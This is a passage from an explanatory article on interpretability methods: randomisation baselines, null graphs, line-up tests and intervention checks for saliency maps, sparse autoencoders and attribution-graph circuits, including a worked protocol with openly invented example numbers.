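
A simpler improvement is to add a baseline that shows how much similarity to expect. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts, compares maps from differently randomised models with one another. Those maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's map, which suggests that the input and the network's structure produce a common pattern by themselves.

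### How people read highlighted words

Even a map that depends on the model can mislead its readers. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies of how people read sentences whose words are shaded by importance. In the first, 50 people each saw 150 short English review sentences and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers assigned the shading at random so they could separate its effect from that of the words.

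Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people mostly used the information they were given. But with the same shading, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may occur because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words also got higher ratings in shorter sentences, when they expressed strong feelings, and when they were shaded darker than the words around them.

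The effect of word length also appeared in a German study with 25 people, who believed the model was checking facts, and in a study where 60 people saw real scores from integrated gradients. Most other effects appeared in only one or two of the three studies.

The last study also tested two remedies. Showing bars of equal width above the words removed the effect of word length, because long words no longer got more ink. The bars did not stop people from judging words relative to one another, although Schuff and colleagues had expected them to. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted errors stopped ratings from drifting during the session, but created a different bias for word length.

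Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and analysed answers from 64 people in one experiment and 36 in another. When the shading was random, a strongly shaded "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly shaded but unrelated neighbour tended to make a word seem less important. When the shading showed real scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so the evidence that neighbours have an effect is stronger than the evidence for which side it comes from.

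Jacovi and colleagues recruited members of the public online, and they describe their study only as proof that such effects exist. Similar effects may still occur in circuit diagrams. If an author fills boxes with colour and makes them wide enough for their labels, "capital of a US state" gets more colour than "Texas" at the same influence score. Readers might also see adjacent boxes labelled "Dallas" and "Texas" as more important because they are next to each other, as they do with words in a phrase.

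### What carries over to circuit diagrams

The labels in an attribution graph are like the bird's outline. A reader of the acronym prompt expects "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" in the explanation, and features for those words would probably be active even if the arrows between them were wrong. Recognising the prompt's words in the diagram is therefore weak evidence that the diagram shows how the model uses them.

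Multiplication by the input has an even closer counterpart in circuit diagrams, because every edge weight includes the source feature's activation. If someone replaced all the linear weights with random numbers of similar size, a feature with an activation of 10 would still have edges ten times as strong, on average, as a feature with an activation of 1. The cancellation that protected the text maps can't occur within this factor, because each feature has a single activation, which is never negative. A ranking of the strongest sources could therefore stay partly the same even after randomization erased everything the model had learned about how features interact.

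Taking absolute values also made saliency maps from random and trained models look alike. It similarly gives U in the earlier five-node example a high influence score, although U's effects nearly cancel.

The test is harder to apply to attribution graphs. A gradient map requires only the network and an image, but an attribution graph also requires a transcoder trained on the original model's activity. If the model's weights are randomised, the old transcoder would no longer fit and a new one would have different features, so researchers have to decide what to randomise and what to compare.

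Circuit diagrams also contain more specific claims than saliency maps. An arrow from "Digital" to "say D_" has a source, a target, a sign and a size. It implies that weakening the first feature will weaken the second, which researchers can test in the original model. A saliency map usually gives only a score for each pixel, with no intermediate steps to check.

Hiding pixels and altering internal features are both interventions, so they differ only in degree. But in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues give reasons to doubt that masking tests show what caused the network's answer. A partly hidden photo may also be unlike anything the network saw in training. Altering internal features can also push a model into unusual states, but researchers can at least check whether the predicted target changes.

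For circuits, randomising the model's weights can therefore show whether a method responds to what the model has learned, while interventions test particular arrows. An attribution graph could change completely when the weights are randomised and still exaggerate the role of a step. For example, Ameisen and colleagues discovered that the "say _A" step was weak only after they altered it in the model.

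## Testing circuits against random models, tasks and graphs

Researchers have already run randomisation tests on features. Two large ones used *sparse autoencoders*, which work like transcoders except that they reproduce a layer's activity from that same activity.

### Readable features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They then repeated the training on four altered versions of each model:

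- one with random numbers in place of all the weights, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- one randomised in the same way, except for the weights that turn tokens into internal activity and internal activity into logits;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token fresh random numbers each time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

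A language model labeled 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, basing each label on passages that strongly activated the feature. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The trained and randomised models often scored about the same. For the largest model, the trained and randomised results overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Good label scores therefore seem to require little more than a consistent representation for each word, which a model with random weights also has.

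In the smallest model, however, features from the randomised versions scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which similar scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and a study of chess in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models.

The features also differed in a way the scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues measured the *entropy* of each feature's activity, which is how widely the activity spreads over different tokens. A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in randomised models it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way. The largest trained model also had features that fitted their labels even though they were active on many different tokens, and its randomised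 versions largely lacked such features.

Some feature labels from the random models sound sophisticated. One feature in a fully randomised model got a label about people or entities that have authority over something. Its three strongest passages mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, so the feature detects the fragment "Stark", and the language model's label describes a concept made up to connect the passages.

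### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the output. They tested three baselines:

- a *frozen decoder*, with random decoder directions that training couldn't change;
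- a *soft-frozen decoder*, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points;
- a *frozen encoder*, with random encoder directions that training couldn't change.

The table gives results for one autoencoder design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reproduces the layer's activity. Probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

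| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On a test of labels where guessing gives 0.5, the fully trained features scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen features scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

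Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained version on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5.

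The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some new, learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and this leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible learned part to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. These scores are still fairly high, so the general warning holds, although "match" is too strong a word.

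Their test on artificial data is more worrying for circuit diagrams. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If transcoders behave similarly, an attribution graph could have small error nodes and a high completeness score even though its boxes represent the wrong units.

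### What a readable label is worth

Neither study tested transcoders, so the numbers may not apply to attribution graphs. The warning about labels probably still applies, because researchers name transcoder features in much the same way.

Boxes named after single words in the prompt are the weakest evidence of learning. A random version of the model in the acronym example would probably have a "Digital" feature too. A feature that fits many different words, such as one active on several Texan cities, is better evidence because random models rarely produce such features.

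The soft-frozen features also add to the earlier evidence that a readable label can be a poor guide to a feature's effects. Their labels remained readable even though their decoder directions, which help determine the arrows leaving a box, stayed close to random ones.

### Good performance from random weights

Masks can also perform well in random models. The nonsense pronoun experiment described earlier changed the task but used a trained model. Before that, image recognition researchers had tested masks on an ordinary task in a network that had never been trained.

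An untrained classifier of handwritten digits is right about 10% of the time, by chance. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) raised accuracy to as much as 80% by setting some of the random weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. The same approach reached 24% on small colour photos in ten classes. The researchers used a trained copy of the network to choose which weights to zero, so their choice contained information from training.

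Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, learned the mask directly. They gave every weight an adjustable score, kept the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer, and trained the scores without changing the weights. A large random network masked this way reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 classes. A smaller trained network with about as many weights as the mask kept was equally accurate, while the large network reached 78.1% after ordinary training. The random weights within each layer were all the same size and differed only in sign. With normally distributed weights, the masked network reached 68%.

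Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If each has a chance q of working well, the chance that none of S subnetworks does is roughly (1 − q)^S. If q is one in a million and S is ten million, that chance is about 0.005%, and real networks have far more subnetworks.

Learning a mask is itself a kind of training, so a circuit's good performance can come from the search instead of the model. This doesn't mean that a random language model contains a ten-node circuit for every task, since the ImageNet mask kept more than 20 million weights. Anyone who prunes a model with a learned mask could run the same search on a randomised copy and report how many nodes each needs. A 30-node circuit would be much more impressive if the random copy needed 3,000 nodes than if it needed 40.

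### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the analysis, which was standard at the time, made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any explanation that a method finds in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

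The paper's main experiments use *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. In a small Pythia model, by contrast, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the trained model's final layers clearly outperformed those of copies that had the same word representations but random layers above them.

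To compare a result with random versions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula:

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random versions)

If none of 19 random versions does as well as the real one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Using more versions allows a smaller p.

### Three null comparisons for an attribution graph

The same formula works for circuits once the researcher has *null graphs*, which are built without the structure the real graph is supposed to show. Researchers can make them in at least three ways, and each tests a different claim.

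#### Randomise the model and retrain the transcoder

1. Replace the model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the word representations.
2. Train a new transcoder on the random model, with the same text, number of features and sparsity.
3. Trace the same prompt to the same output token, even though the random model is unlikely to predict it.
4. Prune, group and label the graph by the same rules, preferably with someone who doesn't know which model it came from.
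5. Compare label scores, completeness scores and the share of influence that reaches the output from each word.

If the random graphs score as well as the real one, readable boxes and high completeness are not evidence of learning. If the real graph scores much better, the researcher can rule out that the text and the network's structure alone produced the result, although individual arrows could still be wrong.

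This comparison takes the most compute, because every null graph needs its own transcoder. Randomising one layer at a time saves little compute, since activity in later layers also changes. It would also help to train a second transcoder on the original model from a different random start, to see how much two graphs of the same model differ.

#### Shuffle the edges

1. Take the pruned graph and pick two edges at random, such as "Digital" to "say D_" and "Analytics" to "say _A".
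2. Swap their targets, giving "Digital" to "say _A" and "Analytics" to "say D_".
3. Reject the swap if it duplicates an existing edge or sends a signal backwards through the layers or the text.
4. Repeat until the edges are thoroughly mixed, then recalculate the influence scores.

Each node in a shuffled graph keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing edges. If a node's influence score is as high in most shuffled graphs as in the real one, its prominence probably comes from its number of connections and its position in the network, and the particular connections matter little. If word features no longer lead to the right initials after shuffling, the number of connections can't explain why they do in the real graph.

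A published schematic is often too small for this test. If three words each connect to a different one of three initials, only six arrangements are possible, so a shuffle produces the correct one 1 time in 6. In a very dense graph, most swaps would duplicate existing edges, so shuffling the weights among the edges would be more informative.

Shuffling the edge weights tests only whether their arrangement matters to a claim about the graph. It can't show whether the original weights were correct, because it doesn't involve the model.

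#### Draw random subgraphs of equal size

1. Count the nodes or edges in the proposed circuit.
2. Draw the same number at random from the full graph, in connected paths from the prompt to the output.
3. For a stricter test, match the circuit's layers, token positions and influence scores as well.
4. Measure how well each subgraph reproduces the model's behaviour, and compare the results with those of the proposed circuit.

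Comparing a circuit with random circuits can rule out the possibility that any selection of that size would have worked. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for published circuits of attention heads and MLP layers in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They drew 100 random circuits at each of several sizes. Two GPT-2 circuits, one for working out who receives an object and one for choosing a later year, matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Two circuits from smaller models did better than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

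But a circuit can beat random subgraphs and still include edges it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit without making it less faithful. They also tested whether removing each of four circuits from its model did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. For one of them, a circuit for completing Python documentation, it did not.

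Parekh compared circuits from attribution graphs with random selections. With nine threshold settings, the consensus circuit retained more influence than random edges on all 20 Llama prompts, a clearer result than on Gemma. In the patching test described earlier, random nodes shifted the logits more than nodes with influence scores matched to the consensus, which is strange if influence is a good guide to importance. This may be because the random draws included some of the consensus nodes.

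Comparing a circuit with random subgraphs also can't show that it is the only explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two nodes, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so each node reproduces the model perfectly with the other switched off. A researcher who found either circuit would see that it outperforms most random alternatives and might publish a diagram that omits half the mechanism.

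### The line-up test

These comparisons produce numbers, but readers usually judge a circuit from a picture. Statisticians have a test for such visual judgements, which Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009 and Wickham and colleagues introduced to visualisation researchers in 2010. As in a police line-up, a viewer who hasn't seen the data tries to pick the real plot out from among null plots. With 19 null plots, a random guess succeeds 1 time in 20.

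A researcher with a scatter plot of height against weight, for example, could make the null plots by shuffling the weights among the people. If the viewer can't find the real plot, any pattern the researcher saw in it is no clearer than the patterns that chance produces.

More viewers make the test stronger. If five people guess independently, the chance that two or more pick the real plot is 1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 2.3%. Each person should get a fresh set of null plots, because one odd-looking null plot could otherwise mislead them all.

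To test an attribution graph, a researcher could shuffle its edges 19 times, draw all 20 graphs with the same automatic layout method, line-width scale and colours, and ask viewers to pick out the real one. A hand-drawn schematic wouldn't work, because its author has arranged the boxes to suit the real arrows. The shuffled versions would have more crossing lines, so viewers could find the real one just by picking the tidiest.

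Labels need similar care. With labels, a viewer could look for the graph in which "Digital" leads to "say D_", so the test would show whether the arrows fit the labels better than chance. Without them, it would show only whether the graph's overall shape is unusual, which matters less to most readers. But a feature may have been named "say D_" because it promotes tokens starting with D, and then its arrow to "DAG" is guaranteed to look right. The researcher should therefore leave out any arrows that helped to name the features.

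The other two kinds of null graph would test different things. If experts couldn't tell the real diagram from 19 made with random models, its plausible appearance would not be evidence that the model had learned the mechanism. If they couldn't tell it from 19 random subgraphs of the same model, the circuit would look no more coherent than an arbitrary selection. It might still affect the model's output more than the random subgraphs do, because a line-up tests only whether people can see a difference between the diagrams.

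## Checking drawn importance against interventions in the model

Researchers test whether a box in a diagram matters in the model by changing the features it represents in the original model and comparing the result with the graph's prediction.

*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes three such tests on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph leads from Dallas through a "Texas" box and a "capital" box to Austin. The model answered "Texas" when Lin suppressed the "capital" box, and "Albany", the capital of New York, when Lin suppressed the "Texas" box. Adding a California feature made it answer "Sacramento".

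Lin calls the first two results fairly strong evidence for the circuit but not proof. The Sacramento result is more specific, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin" but few would make it output the capital of the state the researcher had put in. But a California feature might promote "Sacramento" directly, without using the "capital" box.

### How constrained patching works

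A cross-layer feature is awkward to change because it writes to several layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and part of layer 3's output depends on layer 2's output. If a researcher subtracts the feature at both layers while the model runs, layer 3's output changes twice, once from the subtraction and once from the change in layer 2.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with *constrained patching*:

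1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Multiply the feature's activation by a chosen factor and calculate how this changes each MLP output in a chosen range of layers.
3. Fix the MLP outputs in that range at their new values, so they can't respond to one another.
4. Let the model compute the later layers, with the attention patterns still fixed.

Multiplying a feature's activation by 0 removes the feature, and multiplying it by −1 reverses it. For an activation of 4, these are changes of −4 and −8, so reversing a feature changes its activation twice as much as removing it. Ameisen and colleagues often had to reverse features, or make even larger changes, to affect the output noticeably. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

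Some of the results are nearly certain in advance. Suppose the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting the answer. The arrow from A to B is a fixed linear effect, so suppressing A almost always lowers B, and must lower it if the patched range ends at B's layer. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether C also falls and the answer becomes less likely.

### Acronyms and addition

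In the acronym graph, reversing the features for each word reduced activity in the box for its initial. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also reduced activity in the "say DA_" box, consistent with the arrows. The Michael Jordan graph has two parallel paths, one from the word "sport" and one from the name. Ablating either starting box greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but had less effect on the other box, so the paths seem largely separate.

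When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "_6" features for 36 + 59, the final-digit path collapsed, but the features for the sum's approximate size mostly remained active. Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and the final digit was that of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 from 59 twice.

By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take the pattern too seriously. They have much stronger evidence that the two paths are separate than they do for this explanation of the digit 8, because they also ran the opposite test. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes disrupted the size path but not the final-digit path.

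### What the validation numbers support

These case studies test arrows that someone had already found interesting. Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader checks.

The first is the 20-prompt comparison mentioned earlier, in which influence scores predicted ablation effects best, followed by direct edges to the output and then activations. A feature's indirect paths therefore contain useful information that its direct edge to the output lacks.

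The second check tested whether feature A's influence on feature B matched the effect on B of ablating A. Over 20 prompts, the Spearman rank correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. In the three example plots, few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

The third compared the local replacement model with the original after the same perturbation. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The appendix gives a range of about 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest transcoder. The changes then diverged over later layers, more in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model holds normalisation fixed.

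Together, these results support using influence to decide which features to inspect first, but they don't validate each arrow. With a rank correlation of 0.72, influence would still rank about one in four pairs of connections in the wrong order if influence and effect followed a joint normal distribution. The second check also used absolute values, since influence has no sign, so it couldn't detect an arrow with the right target but the wrong sign. Errors also build up over layers, so a long path from a word to the answer is less reliable than any one of its steps.

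### Choices that favour the graph

Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse and name several reasons.

They held attention patterns fixed both when they built the graphs and when they tested them, so the test can't reveal a feature that works by changing where the model attends. If "National" affects the acronym mainly in this way, as they suspect, the graph and constrained patching would both wrongly indicate that the word hardly matters.

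Interventions used to check a circuit diagram usually change several features at once. If suppressing six features drawn as one box lowers the answer's logit by 3, each feature might contribute 0.5, or one might account for the whole drop. The experiment is evidence that the box as a whole affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the researcher was right to group those six features together.

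They also tried different ranges of layers and typically reported the one with the largest effect. Searching is useful because a range that is too long can hide a real effect. The "Analytics" features work mainly through boxes at layer 13 and beyond, so a patch that also holds those layers fixed stops the boxes from responding. But picking the largest result inflates it. If the effects in ten ranges were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the largest would average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The real inflation is probably smaller because neighbouring ranges give similar results, but any control still needs the same search over ranges.

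### Why a real contributor can look inert

An ablation can also make a feature look less important than it is. Suppose feature A adds 4 to the answer's logit and also suppresses a backup, feature C. C gets +3 from elsewhere and −5 from A, which totals −2, so it is inactive and has no node in the graph. If a researcher removes A, C activates at 3 and, through a linear weight of 1, adds 3 to the answer's logit, so the logit falls by only 1 instead of 4.

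| Features removed | Change in the answer's logit |
|---|---|
| A | −1 |
| C | 0 |
| A and C | −4 |

A supplies all 4 units in the normal run, but removing it alone lowers the total by only 1 because backups make up the rest. Ameisen and colleagues give this kind of self-correction as one reason ablation results may not match the graph. Constrained patching stops backups from responding inside the patched range but not after it. Ameisen and colleagues also argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the model could work without it, because several mechanisms often work in parallel.

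The choice of measurement can also hide a contributor. If the right answer leads its only rival by 7 logits, its probability is 99.9%. Removing a feature that supplies 2 of those logits lowers the probability only to 99.3%. With a lead of 1 logit, losing the same 2 logits would cut the probability from 73% to 27%. Comparing changes in logits is therefore safer than comparing changes in probability.

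A small ablation effect can mean that the graph overstates the feature's importance or that another part of the model compensated for the feature's removal. Removing the feature together with its likely backups can help distinguish these explanations.

### Earlier tests of whole circuits

Before attribution graphs, researchers mostly tested whole circuits of attention heads and MLP layers. A common *faithfulness metric* ablates everything outside the circuit and calculates how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains:

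recovered share = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on seemingly minor choices in the ablation method. Earlier work had reported a score of 87% for GPT-2's circuit for working out who receives an object. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes gave substantially higher scores, and ablating at every token position gave lower ones. The method that best matched the published hypothesis gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the correct answer more strongly than the full model did.

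The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly. One of its edges carries useful information only about token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activity with zeros destroys this information and makes the edge seem essential, while replacing it with activity from another input preserves the information and makes the edge seem useless. Neither result is wrong, because the first ablation measures the effect of removing everything the edge carries and the second measures only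 the effect of changing what varies between inputs.

Shi and colleagues turned such judgments into statistical tests of three properties of an ideal circuit: it matches the model's performance, removing it leaves nothing related to that performance, and it contains no unnecessary edges. Two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and the two from GPT-2 passed none, although they beat random circuits.

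One study found that when activity was replaced with values from altered prompts, knocking out either of the GPT-2 circuits did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen when activity was replaced with zeros. A large drop after an ablation is therefore not enough to show that a circuit contains the whole mechanism.

### What newer tests have found

Newer studies compare predicted and measured effects for individual connections, and most show that the scores are useful for ranking. *DifFRACT* tested 86 graphs from its image generator. In each graph, it took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets.

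For the strongest pairs, the influence predicted by the graph closely matched the measured effect of intervening. Among weaker pairs, effects could differ tenfold or more even when the graph predicted about the same influence. A reader can probably trust that a dominant connection matters, but has little reason to trust the order of the moderate ones. Using only the 30 leading features may have lowered the correlations somewhat, because similar features are harder to rank.

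Two other studies report good agreement on easier tests. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scored whole components of the Pythia models and found rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 between the scores and the effects of cutting the components' communication. It compared components only within a layer, whereas readers of a circuit diagram may also compare them across layers. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) ran 36,000 interventions on graphs of conversations and found substantial agreement between edge weights and effects. But it tested only the 40 heaviest edges between layers in each graph, so it couldn't find important connections whose weights were too low.

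To find important connections that a score misses, researchers have to ablate every connection. *FlyHack* (2026) did this in models of fly vision, whose wiring follows that of a real fly, and compared the results with two gradient-based scores for 20 combinations of model and behaviour. It took the 20 connections that mattered most in each combination, 400 in total. One scoring method left 127 of these outside its own top 40, and the other left out 72. About half of the missed connections were inhibitory. The scores still ranked important connections highly overall, but their sizes were meaningful only for the kind of ablation they had been designed to predict.

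These models and scores are quite different from attribution graphs, so the miss rates may not apply to those graphs. The problem with inhibitory connections probably does apply, at least in part, because attribution graphs omit the features that inhibition has switched off.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined ablations of single features in four language models and found that predictions of the effect from gradients had the correct sign far more often than predictions from probes. This is encouraging for attribution graphs, whose edges also come from gradients, but the influence score discards the sign.

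A feature's role can also change between prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* selected features using one sentence, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a later year. It then examined them on about 100 versions with different starting years. The feature ranked 14th of 137 was active only for starting years below 27 and promoted small numbers while suppressing large ones, roughly the opposite of what the task requires. Another was active only for the year 11. Goodfire calculated these features' contributions to the logits without ablating them, but the results are a good reason to test a box on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

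### What a control should match

A control shows what the same intervention does to features that the diagram doesn't highlight. Random features are a weak control because many of them do very little. A better control uses the same number of features as the highlighted set, at similar layers and token positions and with similar activations, so that both interventions perturb the model by about the same amount.

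The control features should also have influence scores similar to the box's if the question is whether the box has as much effect as its score suggests. Parekh's patching test, described earlier, included controls of this kind. Features with ordinary scores are enough to test whether the box matters more than most features.

A control also has to differ from what is being tested. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compared its labelled supernodes with alternatives that included shuffled labels and the most influential features. In the Dallas graph, about 90% of the top 21 features belonged to the labelled supernodes, so the comparison with the most influential features is a weak test of what the labels add. The project also included an influence-matched test on four subjects, and its result was in the same direction as the main result.

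### A protocol for one prominent box

Suppose a published schematic of the acronym graph draws "say D_" in the centre, with six features and thick arrows. A researcher could check the importance of "say D_" as follows.

1. Write down the prediction. Removing the six features should lower the lead of "DAG" over its closest rival by more than removing ordinary features does. It should also weaken "say DA_" and leave "say _A" nearly unchanged.
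2. Rebuild the box at pruning thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, using the same grouping rule. If it contains three features at one threshold and nine at another, test both versions as well as the published one.
3. For each version, choose 19 control sets with ordinary influence scores and 19 with similar scores, matched as above. Exclude features that belong to any version of the box.
4. Set the features in each group to zero, and give the box and the controls the same choice of layer ranges. Repeat the test with attention free to change.
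5. Run the same software without changing any feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this baseline so that errors in reconstructing the model's activity don't count as effects of the feature.
6. Repeat everything on new prompts. In 30 of them, the box's letter should matter, as in "The Regional Data Archive Group (R", which should continue with "DAG". In another 30 it shouldn't, as in "The Regional Marine Archive Group (R", which should continue with "MAG".

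The results might look like this, with invented numbers for the change in the right answer's lead:

| Prompts | "say D_" box | Ordinary controls (median) | Controls with similar influence (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −1.8 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| New prompts that need a D | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| New prompts that need another letter | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

If the box's effect on the original prompt is larger than the effects of all 19 ordinary controls, the earlier formula for random versions gives p = 0.05. The box's effect is also about as large as those of other boxes with similar scores, and it appears only when the answer needs a D, so the box's prominence and label both seem fair. Some of its features may be inactive on the new prompts, and the researcher should report how often that happens instead of dropping those prompts.

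If removing the box had changed the lead by only −0.3 on the original prompt, its score would look too high. Before concluding that, the researcher should look for features that became active after the removal and remove them too. If the lead then falls by much more than the sum of the separate effects, the box contributes to the answer, but other features can compensate when it is removed. If the lead barely moves, and letting attention patterns change makes no difference, the box probably shouldn't be in the centre of the diagram.
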